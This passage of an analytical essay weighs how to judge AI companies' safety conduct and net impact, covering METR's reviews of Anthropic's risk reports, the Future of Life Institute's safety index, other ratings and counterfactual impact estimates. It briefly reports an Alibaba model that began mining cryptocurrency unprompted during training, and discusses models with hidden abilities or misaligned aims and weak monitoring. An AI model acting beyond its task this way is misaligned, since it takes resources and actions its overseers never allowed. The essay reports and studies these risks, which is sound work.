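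The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, so the size of the effect was uncertain. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that study online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap between the ratings was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large.

This bias probably carries over to companies in part. It doesn't seem to depend on the decision-maker being one person, and outsiders usually know much less about an AI company's decision than the students knew about the doctor's. But knowing less also makes it more reasonable for outsiders to rely on outcomes. For now, the bias probably favours AI companies, because none of their models has caused a catastrophe. When the risk is extinction, the bias would always favour them, because nobody would survive the bad outcome to judge the company responsible.

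Other experiments suggest that people care about more than acts and their results. Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued in 2015 that people judge acts partly to learn what kind of person they are dealing with. In one study they drew on, two men learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats his girlfriend, and the other beats his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought beating the woman was the worse act, but the man who beat the cat was the worse person. In another study, people thought someone who sacrificed one life to save several had done the right thing, but thought less of that person's character.

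These experiments show that ordinary people can judge character and acts separately, but not that they do it well. A small, vivid act may also be weaker evidence of a company's character than of a person's. The man who beat the cat made the decision alone, whereas a misleading letter to Congress might come from a company's leadership or from a few people in its policy office, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

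### Why the risk was low

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's conclusion that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

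To see why the reason matters, imagine two companies, Alder and Cedar. Cedar has fallen behind, and its models are much weaker than Alder's. A catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, would try to, and gets past the safeguards.

| | Models able to cause a catastrophe | Would try, if able | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cedar | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
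| Cedar, once its models match Alder's | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

Alder and Cedar both pose little risk today, but their conduct should be judged differently. Alder's risk is low because of its own work, while Cedar's is low because its models are weak, and Cedar is working hard to make them stronger.

Anthropic is not Cedar, and METR did not find its safeguards worthless. But Anthropic earns little credit from METR's verdict of low risk, because it did not keep its models weak out of caution. In August its staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A company that held back a stronger model because it could not control that model would deserve credit for its models' limits.

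Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. It rates catastrophic harm from a model with unknown and pervasive bad aims as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the models had been more dangerous than they were, Anthropic might not have found out, so it may have been partly lucky, like the rescuer who guesses the right shaft.

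This doesn't make Anthropic reckless. METR also thought the risk was low on the evidence it had, so continuing to use the models was probably reasonable as far as this danger goes. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine its reasoning, since it could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it and did neither. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, and those examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

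In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the evaluators had seen extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied, though with less confidence than before. Missing an early warning is a fault in a company's conduct even if no danger follows, because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high.

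The same questions apply to Anthropic's competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer that publishes no risk report gives reviewers no weak arguments to criticise, and it would be perverse to count that in its favour.

### Risk without consent

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never learns what happened. Most people think he has wronged her, even though she is no worse off. The philosopher John Oberdiek explains this by comparing a risk to a trap laid on land where someone might walk. The trap takes away some of that person's safe paths even if they never step in it.

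If imposing a serious risk on people without their consent is itself wrong, then whether a company has done wrong doesn't depend on how things happen to turn out. On this view, Cedar and Dogwood both wronged people when they launched their models, whether or not anyone poisoned a town. A critic can also say that AI companies are already wronging billions of people who never agreed to the danger. The companies' leaders can't fully answer this by calling the danger small. So8res reports Amodei saying that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high", but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths.

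The usual reply is that everyday activities also impose risks on other people. About one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive, so a ten-mile trip has roughly a one in eight million chance of killing somebody. Drivers do not ask permission from everyone they pass. If people had a right never to face a risk they hadn't accepted, driving to work would violate it.

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why driving is acceptable and roulette is not. Part of the explanation is the size of the risk. The legal scholar George Fletcher added that drivers impose similar risks on one another, whereas the sleeping stranger endangers nobody. Sven Ove Hansson thinks people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. AI companies do badly on Fletcher's test, because most people can't expose them to a comparable danger.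 They might do better on Hansson's test if AI cures diseases everywhere, and worse if most of the gains go to shareholders. So8res asks whether it matters morally when the people building the technology make billions of dollars from it, and on Hansson's view it could.

A company might answer that it reduces the total risk and so imposes none. Surgeons sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without consent because doing nothing would be more dangerous than the operation. That excuse depends on the patient being unable to answer, and the public can answer through elections and laws. Requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, since one person could then block any new technology, but a company can ask for a law that lets an elected government decide whether it may go ahead.

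The answer also assumes that whether a company imposes a risk depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a second gunman with two bullets would have come if the first man hadn't. The first man then cut the stranger's chance of dying from one in three to one in six. But he still pointed a gun at her, and she could ask why he didn't wake her or call the police.

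## What do published safety ratings of AI companies measure?

People who never accepted the risks AI companies create can at least ask how careful those companies are. Hardly anyone can check for themselves, so they depend on published ratings. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute releases twice a year. The summer 2026 edition is the fourth.

### From evidence to a grade

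The institute chose nine companies, mostly by how their models ranked in April on Arena, a public leaderboard. It wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of this came from the companies' own publications, along with news reports and outside tests of their models. The companies could add unpublished information through a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

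Seven reviewers read the evidence, which the institute had sorted into six domains, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The grading sheets define each letter, so all nine companies could get an A. But the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might look mainly at OpenAI's good test results and give it a B for current harms, worth 3 points. Another might look mainly at the lawsuits over users' suicides and give it a D, worth 1 point. The average would be 2 points, a C, the same as if both had given a C. Because individual grades are confidential, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

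The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
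| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Overall scores are rounded down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. By the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, although the text of the institute's report also calls it a C+.

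A domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%.

### Mostly conduct

The institute's indicators can be roughly divided into conduct, character and effects, though several could go in more than one row. The institute does not divide them this way itself.

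| Mostly evidence of | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conduct | 26 | Tests for dangerous abilities, bug bounties, watermarks, the contents of safety frameworks |
| Safety character | 4 | Legal structure, treatment of whistleblowers, frankness about extreme risks, lobbying on safety laws |
| How the company's models behave in tests | 4 | Public safety benchmarks |
| Effects on the world | 2 | Major incidents, military use |
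| Views on whether anyone should build superintelligence | 1 | Endorsing a call to prohibit it |

The difference between conduct and character is clearest for whistleblowing. The index scores the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy out of ten. Anthropic gets 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the others gets more than 1. Meta's policy scores close to the leaders', but the reviewers marked Meta down on a separate indicator that covers how companies have treated people who spoke up. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks the ruling.

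The guidance for that second indicator gives double weight to evidence from the last two years, to reward reform. This weighting is sensible for predicting what a company will do next year, but less useful for finding out whether good behaviour lasts, which is a large part of what character means.

Even the 26 conduct indicators are on the list because somebody thinks the practices reduce risk, which is sometimes debatable. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral publish their models for anyone to download, and this counts in the index as giving outside researchers deep access. But another indicator is whether a company prevents people from training away its models' safeguards, and that is very hard to prevent once people have a copy. Whether publishing a model is careful depends on what people generally do with published models, so a reviewer needs some view about effects to judge conduct.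 That view is about the effects of a practice, as Driver's theory of virtue requires, and the reviewer can hold it without deciding whether Mistral's existence makes the world better.

### Harm without a baseline

The index measures effects through its Current Harms domain. xAI failed that domain after researchers estimated that its chatbot Grok had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. Reviewers also considered lawsuits linking OpenAI's and Google's products to suicides. One of Alibaba's models began mining cryptocurrency without instructions during training, and reviewers gave the company credit for dealing with this properly. Because a good response can limit how much an incident lowers a company's grade, the incidents indicator partly measures conduct.

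This edition is the first to cover military use. Press reports have linked Anthropic's Claude to a strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than a hundred people, many of them young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude, and the official investigation was unfinished when the institute collected its evidence. The institute warned reviewers that some claims about military use were unverified. According to its report, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and xAI have Pentagon contracts and Mistral earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence. Readers cannot check whether the reviewers also considered the other companies' military work without saying so.

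Both indicators concern real effects, but neither comes close to measuring net impact. They count harms and leave out benefits, so a company whose model helped to cure a disease would not score any higher. The indicators also don't compare a company's effects with what would have happened otherwise, including what competitors would have done. On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing any lawful use of Claude, because he wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified networks. After a public backlash, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

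One reviewer praised Anthropic's red lines, which is reasonable as a judgement of its conduct. The index does not require reviewers to determine what the refusal changed, as an impact assessment would. The refusal changed very little if OpenAI's models went on to do whatever Anthropic's would have done, but it may have changed a good deal if the dispute is why OpenAI's contract has that clause.

### The statement that Z.ai signed

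No indicator measures whether a company should exist. The closest one records whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute itself organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Only one of the nine companies' chief executives, Z.ai's, signed. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

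Z.ai has kept building AI, which is not necessarily hypocritical, because the statement it signed calls for a ban that would apply to everyone. A company could also refuse to sign because it thinks superintelligence would be good for people, and still be careful and beneficial. The indicator records a company's opinion about policy, which is only weak evidence about its decision to participate. Signing also cannot have helped Z.ai's grade much, since the indicator is one of ten in a domain where the company got a D.

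Whether a company should exist can still affect its grades, though less openly. The scale for existential safety gives an F to a company that "lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure". The evidence given to reviewers describes Anthropic as having "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". A reviewer who believed this and took the scale literally might have to fail Anthropic, however good its research was. Anthropic averaged a D+, so at least one reviewer did not fail it. But several reviewers complained that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself, and this concern may have lowered both companies' grades.

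The panel also held that companies should keep their promises to pause even if their competitors do not pause. This part of the conduct rating therefore depends on whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer, which is disputed.

### If existential safety counted for half

Weighting the six domains equally is itself a judgment about how much each one matters. A company with straight As in five domains and an F for existential safety would score 20/6 = 3.33, a B+. Anyone who thinks extinction is the main danger from AI will find that grade far too high.

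Suppose that existential safety counts for half of the overall score and the other five domains for a tenth each. Using the points for Anthropic's published letters, the calculation is

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 0.65 + 1.40 = 2.05

A stricter rule would say that no company may score above its grade for existential safety.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Five As and an F for existential safety |
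|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 3.33 (B+) |
| Existential safety counts for half | 2.05 (C) | 1.78 (C-) | 1.57 (D+) | 2.00 (C) |
| No score above existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

The figures in the middle row are probably slightly too low, because they come from letters that seem to round down. The published overall scores provide a check. If a company's overall score is *S* and its exact score for existential safety is *E*, its other five domains add up to 6*S* − *E*, and its new score is

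0.5*E* + 0.1(6*S* − *E*) = 0.6*S* + 0.4*E*

A D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to 1.7, and a D covers scores from 1.0 up to 1.3. Anthropic's new score is therefore between 2.12 and 2.28, OpenAI's between 1.89 and 2.05, and Google DeepMind's between 1.61 and 1.73. These ranges do not overlap, so the order of the three companies is the same wherever each score falls within its range.

Under equal weights, a point for existential safety counts the same as a point in any other area. When existential safety makes up half the score, a point for it counts as much as five points elsewhere, so a company can still make up for having no plan to control superintelligence, but only by doing extremely well on everything else. Under the cap, nothing can make up for it. The cap makes sense if good governance and honest reporting are worthless once a company loses control of its models. It makes less sense to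 someone concerned about Grok's images in their own right, because six of the nine companies, including Meta and xAI, would get the same F.

Anthropic ranks first under all of these rules, though it ties with OpenAI under the cap. The rules only combine the same evidence about the same practices in different ways, so none of them makes the index an impact assessment.

### Promises, papers and disclosure

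Other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Those marks are very low, but a young industry might not be able to match nuclear power yet. To see what is already feasible, Stelling and colleagues calculated the total from the best mark any company got on each criterion. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. This weakens a common excuse, because a company can hardly call a commitment impossible if a competitor has already made it. For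 example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

These scores cover what companies have written in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. That should make companies take their promises more seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The scores also predate the 2026 frameworks, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

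On the website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman assessed what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. The site was last updated in September 2025, so it omits everything the companies have done since, including Anthropic dropping its unconditional promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of safety research and has extended it to May 2026. The list has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies. A company can raise its count by publishing more research, whether or not that research makes anyone safer.

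The institute also borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain. This shared material is part of the reason these ratings agree that Anthropic is ahead.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers thirteen companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 points out of 100, among the lowest scores in the index's history. A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe, because a company could in principle do well by admitting that it takes few precautions.

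Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If so, that is some evidence that AI companies have characters of their own. Competition pushed four companies to loosen the same kind of promise, but it has not made them all equally secretive. The evidence is not very strong, because companies also have different customers, some of whom insist on more information than others.

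All thirteen companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society or the environment, so even the rating devoted to transparency found almost none of the information needed for an impact assessment.

### What companies keep to themselves

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly. Google's 5.6 for its whistleblowing policy, for example, rests on its survey answers. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the scandal over Grok's images would have hurt its score anyway.

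The transparency index has a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies submitted reports on their own models. The researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney.

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell a bad practice from an undisclosed one, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely say. Reviewers had so little evidence about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral that they did not know what to make of it. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could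 mean that a company treats critics well, or that its critics are too frightened to speak.

Companies in different countries are also harder to compare. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies may respond more to draft laws and official guidance. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers in AI, and companies outside the G7 have less reason to file reports with a G7 scheme. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for these differences, but a Chinese developer that takes the precautions its government expects may still look careless when judged against a list of mostly Western practices.

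Safety culture is the largest gap in the ratings for anyone interested in character. The institute accepts that its focus on what it can document may undervalue culture. Its guidance suggests one good measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence on whistleblowing contains no mention of such a survey at any of the nine companies. A company where engineers routinely stop a launch over a small doubt could therefore get much the same grade as one where they have learned to keep quiet.

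### Graders with opinions

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Axios quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator in its ratings is how companies lobby on AI regulation, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for such regulation. David Krueger, who later signed the statement against Anthropic, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results.

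The institute chose reviewers who it says have no conflicts of interest, and none of this shows otherwise. Having strong opinions about an industry is different from having a financial stake in it. A pacifist who inspects armies can still tell which one treats its prisoners best, though a pacifist may be reluctant to call any army good. If the reviewers graded every company half a grade too harshly, that would not change the ranking. They also seem unlikely to have flattered Anthropic.

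But their views can affect the ranking when an indicator rewards companies for agreeing with them. Reviewers criticised Mistral for playing down the risks of frontier AI, and the index gives credit to leaders who warn about catastrophe. If Mistral turns out to be right about those risks, it will have lost marks for a correct view. It would have done badly anyway, because its models performed poorly on ordinary safety benchmarks and it has published no safety framework. A critic like Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks the field worries too much about future catastrophes, might accept most of the evidence in the index but weight it quite differently.

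Some graders have the opposite problem of being close to the companies. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had already finalised the scores and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

### What an auditor could see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and many co-authors, proposes regular audits of frontier AI companies. Outside auditors would get secure access to unpublished company information, check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with agreed standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

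Audits would fix several of the ratings' weaknesses. An auditor could inspect the protection of model weights, which the Future of Life Institute cannot assess, and would not have to take official reports on trust. Audits could also show more about a company's character. With access to the minutes of ten launch decisions, an auditor could see how often safety staff objected, what delaying would have cost and whose view prevailed. The auditor could then distinguish a company that overruled its safety staff whenever a launch was worth a lot of money from one that sometimes gave up the money, even if both had published the same framework.

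The reliability of a safety review depends a lot on who pays for it, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Reviewers for the index found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models. Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits, but the index's reviewers warned that such laws will achieve little if companies treat them as a formality.

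Even an auditor with access to everything would be rating conduct and character. Birch's records might show what its founders believed about the AI race when they started the company, but they would not establish its net impact.

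## Can anyone tell whether an AI company's existence helps or hurts?

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and led one of its research infrastructure teams, which gave Zarkesh a better view of the company than most auditors would get. That view did not settle whether the company does good. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains that Zarkesh left partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

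Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, good precedents for transparency and extensive work to raise awareness of AI's risks, but thinks the company sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google. It also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Zarkesh worries most that Anthropic's hostile view of China and of its competitors has made cooperation harder. To turn this list into an impact assessment, someone would have to describe the world without Anthropic and put a number on each item.

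### Adding up the channels

An assessor first chooses a counterfactual baseline, then lists the ways the company affects the world, estimates each effect against that baseline, and adds them up.

In the Birch example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% with Birch in business, 23% if careless Dogwood took its place, and 15% if nobody did. The table shows one way to arrive at those totals. Each figure is how many percentage points of risk Birch adds or removes compared with the baseline at the top of the column.

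| Channel | Rivals hire the same people | The field is smaller and slower |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| Racing | 0 | +2.5 |
| Safety research | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Talent drawn from other work | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Influence on laws and rivals | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Protective uses of its products | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **−3.0** | **+5.0** |

Birch behaves identically in both columns. If Dogwood would have hired Birch's engineers, dangerous models would have arrived at about the same time without Birch, so Birch did little to speed up their arrival. Its safety research also counts for more in this case, because Dogwood would have put the same researchers to work on products. If the field would have stayed small without Birch, then Birch caused most of the speed-up, and its staff might otherwise have done useful work for universities or regulators.

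People often leave out the baseline when they argue about real companies. One forum commenter guessed that an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar and Anthropic does 75. On those figures, a dollar spent at Anthropic prevents 25 units of harm if it would otherwise have gone to an average AI company, but adds 75 if it would have gone to something harmless.

Even with the baseline fixed, small errors add up. If the six estimates in the first column have independent errors, each with a standard error of two points, the total has a standard error of 2 × √6, or about 4.9 points, and there is roughly a 27% chance that Birch actually raises the risk. The errors probably are not independent, because the same hunch about Dogwood affects every row. The rows also overlap, since racing speeds up progress, and a careless assessor could count the same lost months twice.

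Most benefits of AI products are not reductions in catastrophic risk, so the assessor also needs a common unit, such as expected deaths, to compare the two. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a hundredth of a percentage point of risk equals 800,000 expected deaths. A company whose medical products save 100,000 people a year would need eight years to make up for that, and longer if a competitor would have sold something similar. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find that the medicines matter more.

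### Estimating a single channel

To judge how a company affects racing, an assessor needs some idea of how companies react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose AI systems may become more capable than is safe. In one pattern it analyses, the company behind always races, while the leader runs ahead to a chosen distance and then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. A close follower shortens that pause, so on this model a careful company could add to the danger just by following closely.

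A company's record so far may reveal little about how it will act under competitive pressure. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Safety research counts in favor of an AI company's existence only if nobody else would have done it as soon or as well. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, people disagree about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One commenter points out that its tools can already identify some misalignment. Another person apparently doubts that people worried about AI safety made the field start earlier or grow faster. If both are right, an assessor would have to give those people little credit for the research, even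 though it is good.

The research is also worth more if the problem is solvable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes AI safety mainly needs operational excellence and people who care. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

People also disagree about how much time a safety-minded company's lead would give it. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) considers what should happen if the world never agrees to a long pause. The leading companies that take the danger seriously could then stop together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else lasts, and spend that time on alignment research. He thinks this plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation. On this view, the value of having a safety-minded company in front depends mainly on how long it can stop. In *Comments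 on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than one month to stop. If CA23 is right, Alexander's plan gives Anthropic a much weaker reason to have raced to the front.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up AI?

In September 2025, a critic argued in a long forum post that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", speeding up AI while giving flawed safety reasons. The critic acknowledged that the post was one-sided. Its evidence comes largely from a book by the journalist Karen Hao and begins with events at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed.

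Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. According to Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then delay its release to allow time to make it safe. In 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic also showed competitors what to try by publishing the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size.

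The critic also challenges the idea that someone else would have done what OpenAI did anyway. Google had invented the technology underlying ChatGPT, but its executives did not invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao reports a Chinese researcher's view that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

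The critic cites Anthropic's leaked 2023 pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable than any then available. Anthropic had earlier given the impression that it would not push the frontier. But in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, it trained its first Claude model and chose to use it for research instead of releasing it, which suggests that going faster was not its only aim.

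An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee had written down in advance possible reasons to quit, and said none had occurred. But the employee did not address the claims one by one, and relied partly on information outsiders cannot see.

An early investor in Anthropic thought that if he and other safety-minded donors had refused to fund the company, ordinary venture capitalists would have done so, perhaps at a higher valuation. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined. Another commenter argued that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, the people building it would be less worried on average, which might matter more than the delay caused by the refusal.

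People disagree even about whether the "faster progress" row is a benefit or a harm. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, argued that slow progress lets powerful hardware pile up unused, so AI improves suddenly once someone uses it. He guessed that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety research that a slower field would have allowed. The critic answered that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them.

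The critic's best evidence is about 2019 and 2020. It makes a fairly persuasive case that OpenAI sped up AI and that Amodei had a large part in it, which is relevant to judging him. But GPT-3 was already out when Anthropic began in 2021, so none of that acceleration counts toward Anthropic's net impact. The evidence that other companies were slow to follow is also strongest for those years, so it supports the "smaller and slower" baseline much better for a company founded in 2015 than for one deciding in 2026 whether to continue.

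### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices?

Anthropic's main answer to the charge of racing is the "race to the top". Amodei meant his October list of costly decisions as a defence of this idea, as Constantin reported in *“I take responsibility”* (2026). The list included holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. These decisions are examples of Anthropic's conduct, but they count towards a race to the top only if they changed what somebody else did.

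Safety frameworks are the best evidence that Anthropic's existence helps. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted one since, and add that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

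However, the idea did not come from Anthropic alone. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR to develop and pitch such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. The British government also asked leading AI companies for such policies before its summit that November, and companies later promised frameworks in an international agreement reached in Seoul. If Anthropic had never existed, METR could have taken the idea to OpenAI, and the governments might have asked for much the same thing. But it is easier to ask for something one company has already done, so Anthropic probably deserves some credit for going first.

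The copies also vary in quality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's review of twelve published policies. All twelve had some mechanism for accountability, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and only eight gave conditions for halting development. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on governance, Anthropic got 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%.

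Frameworks reduce risk only if they change what companies do. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's did, and that without something like it, the company's models would not have become as resistant to certain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). These protections keep the models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says some competitors have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. The competitors' filters are better evidence of a race to the top than the frameworks themselves, although any company might have wanted such filters once its models became as capable.

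Competitors can copy weaknesses as well. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic broadened an exception that let it lower its precautions if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent precautions. About six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but if Anthropic deserves credit for OpenAI's framework, it may also deserve some blame for the clause. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

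Anthropic's new Risk Reports might have been a clearer test of the company's influence if California didn't already require large developers to report much of the same information. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company in March 2026 explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. If competitors now start doing so, it may be hard to tell whether Anthropic's example or the law caused the change.

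Competitors probably did copy some of Anthropic's practices, so the "influence on laws and rivals" row should show some reduction in risk. It's unclear from the evidence whether that reduction is larger than the increase in risk from racing.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

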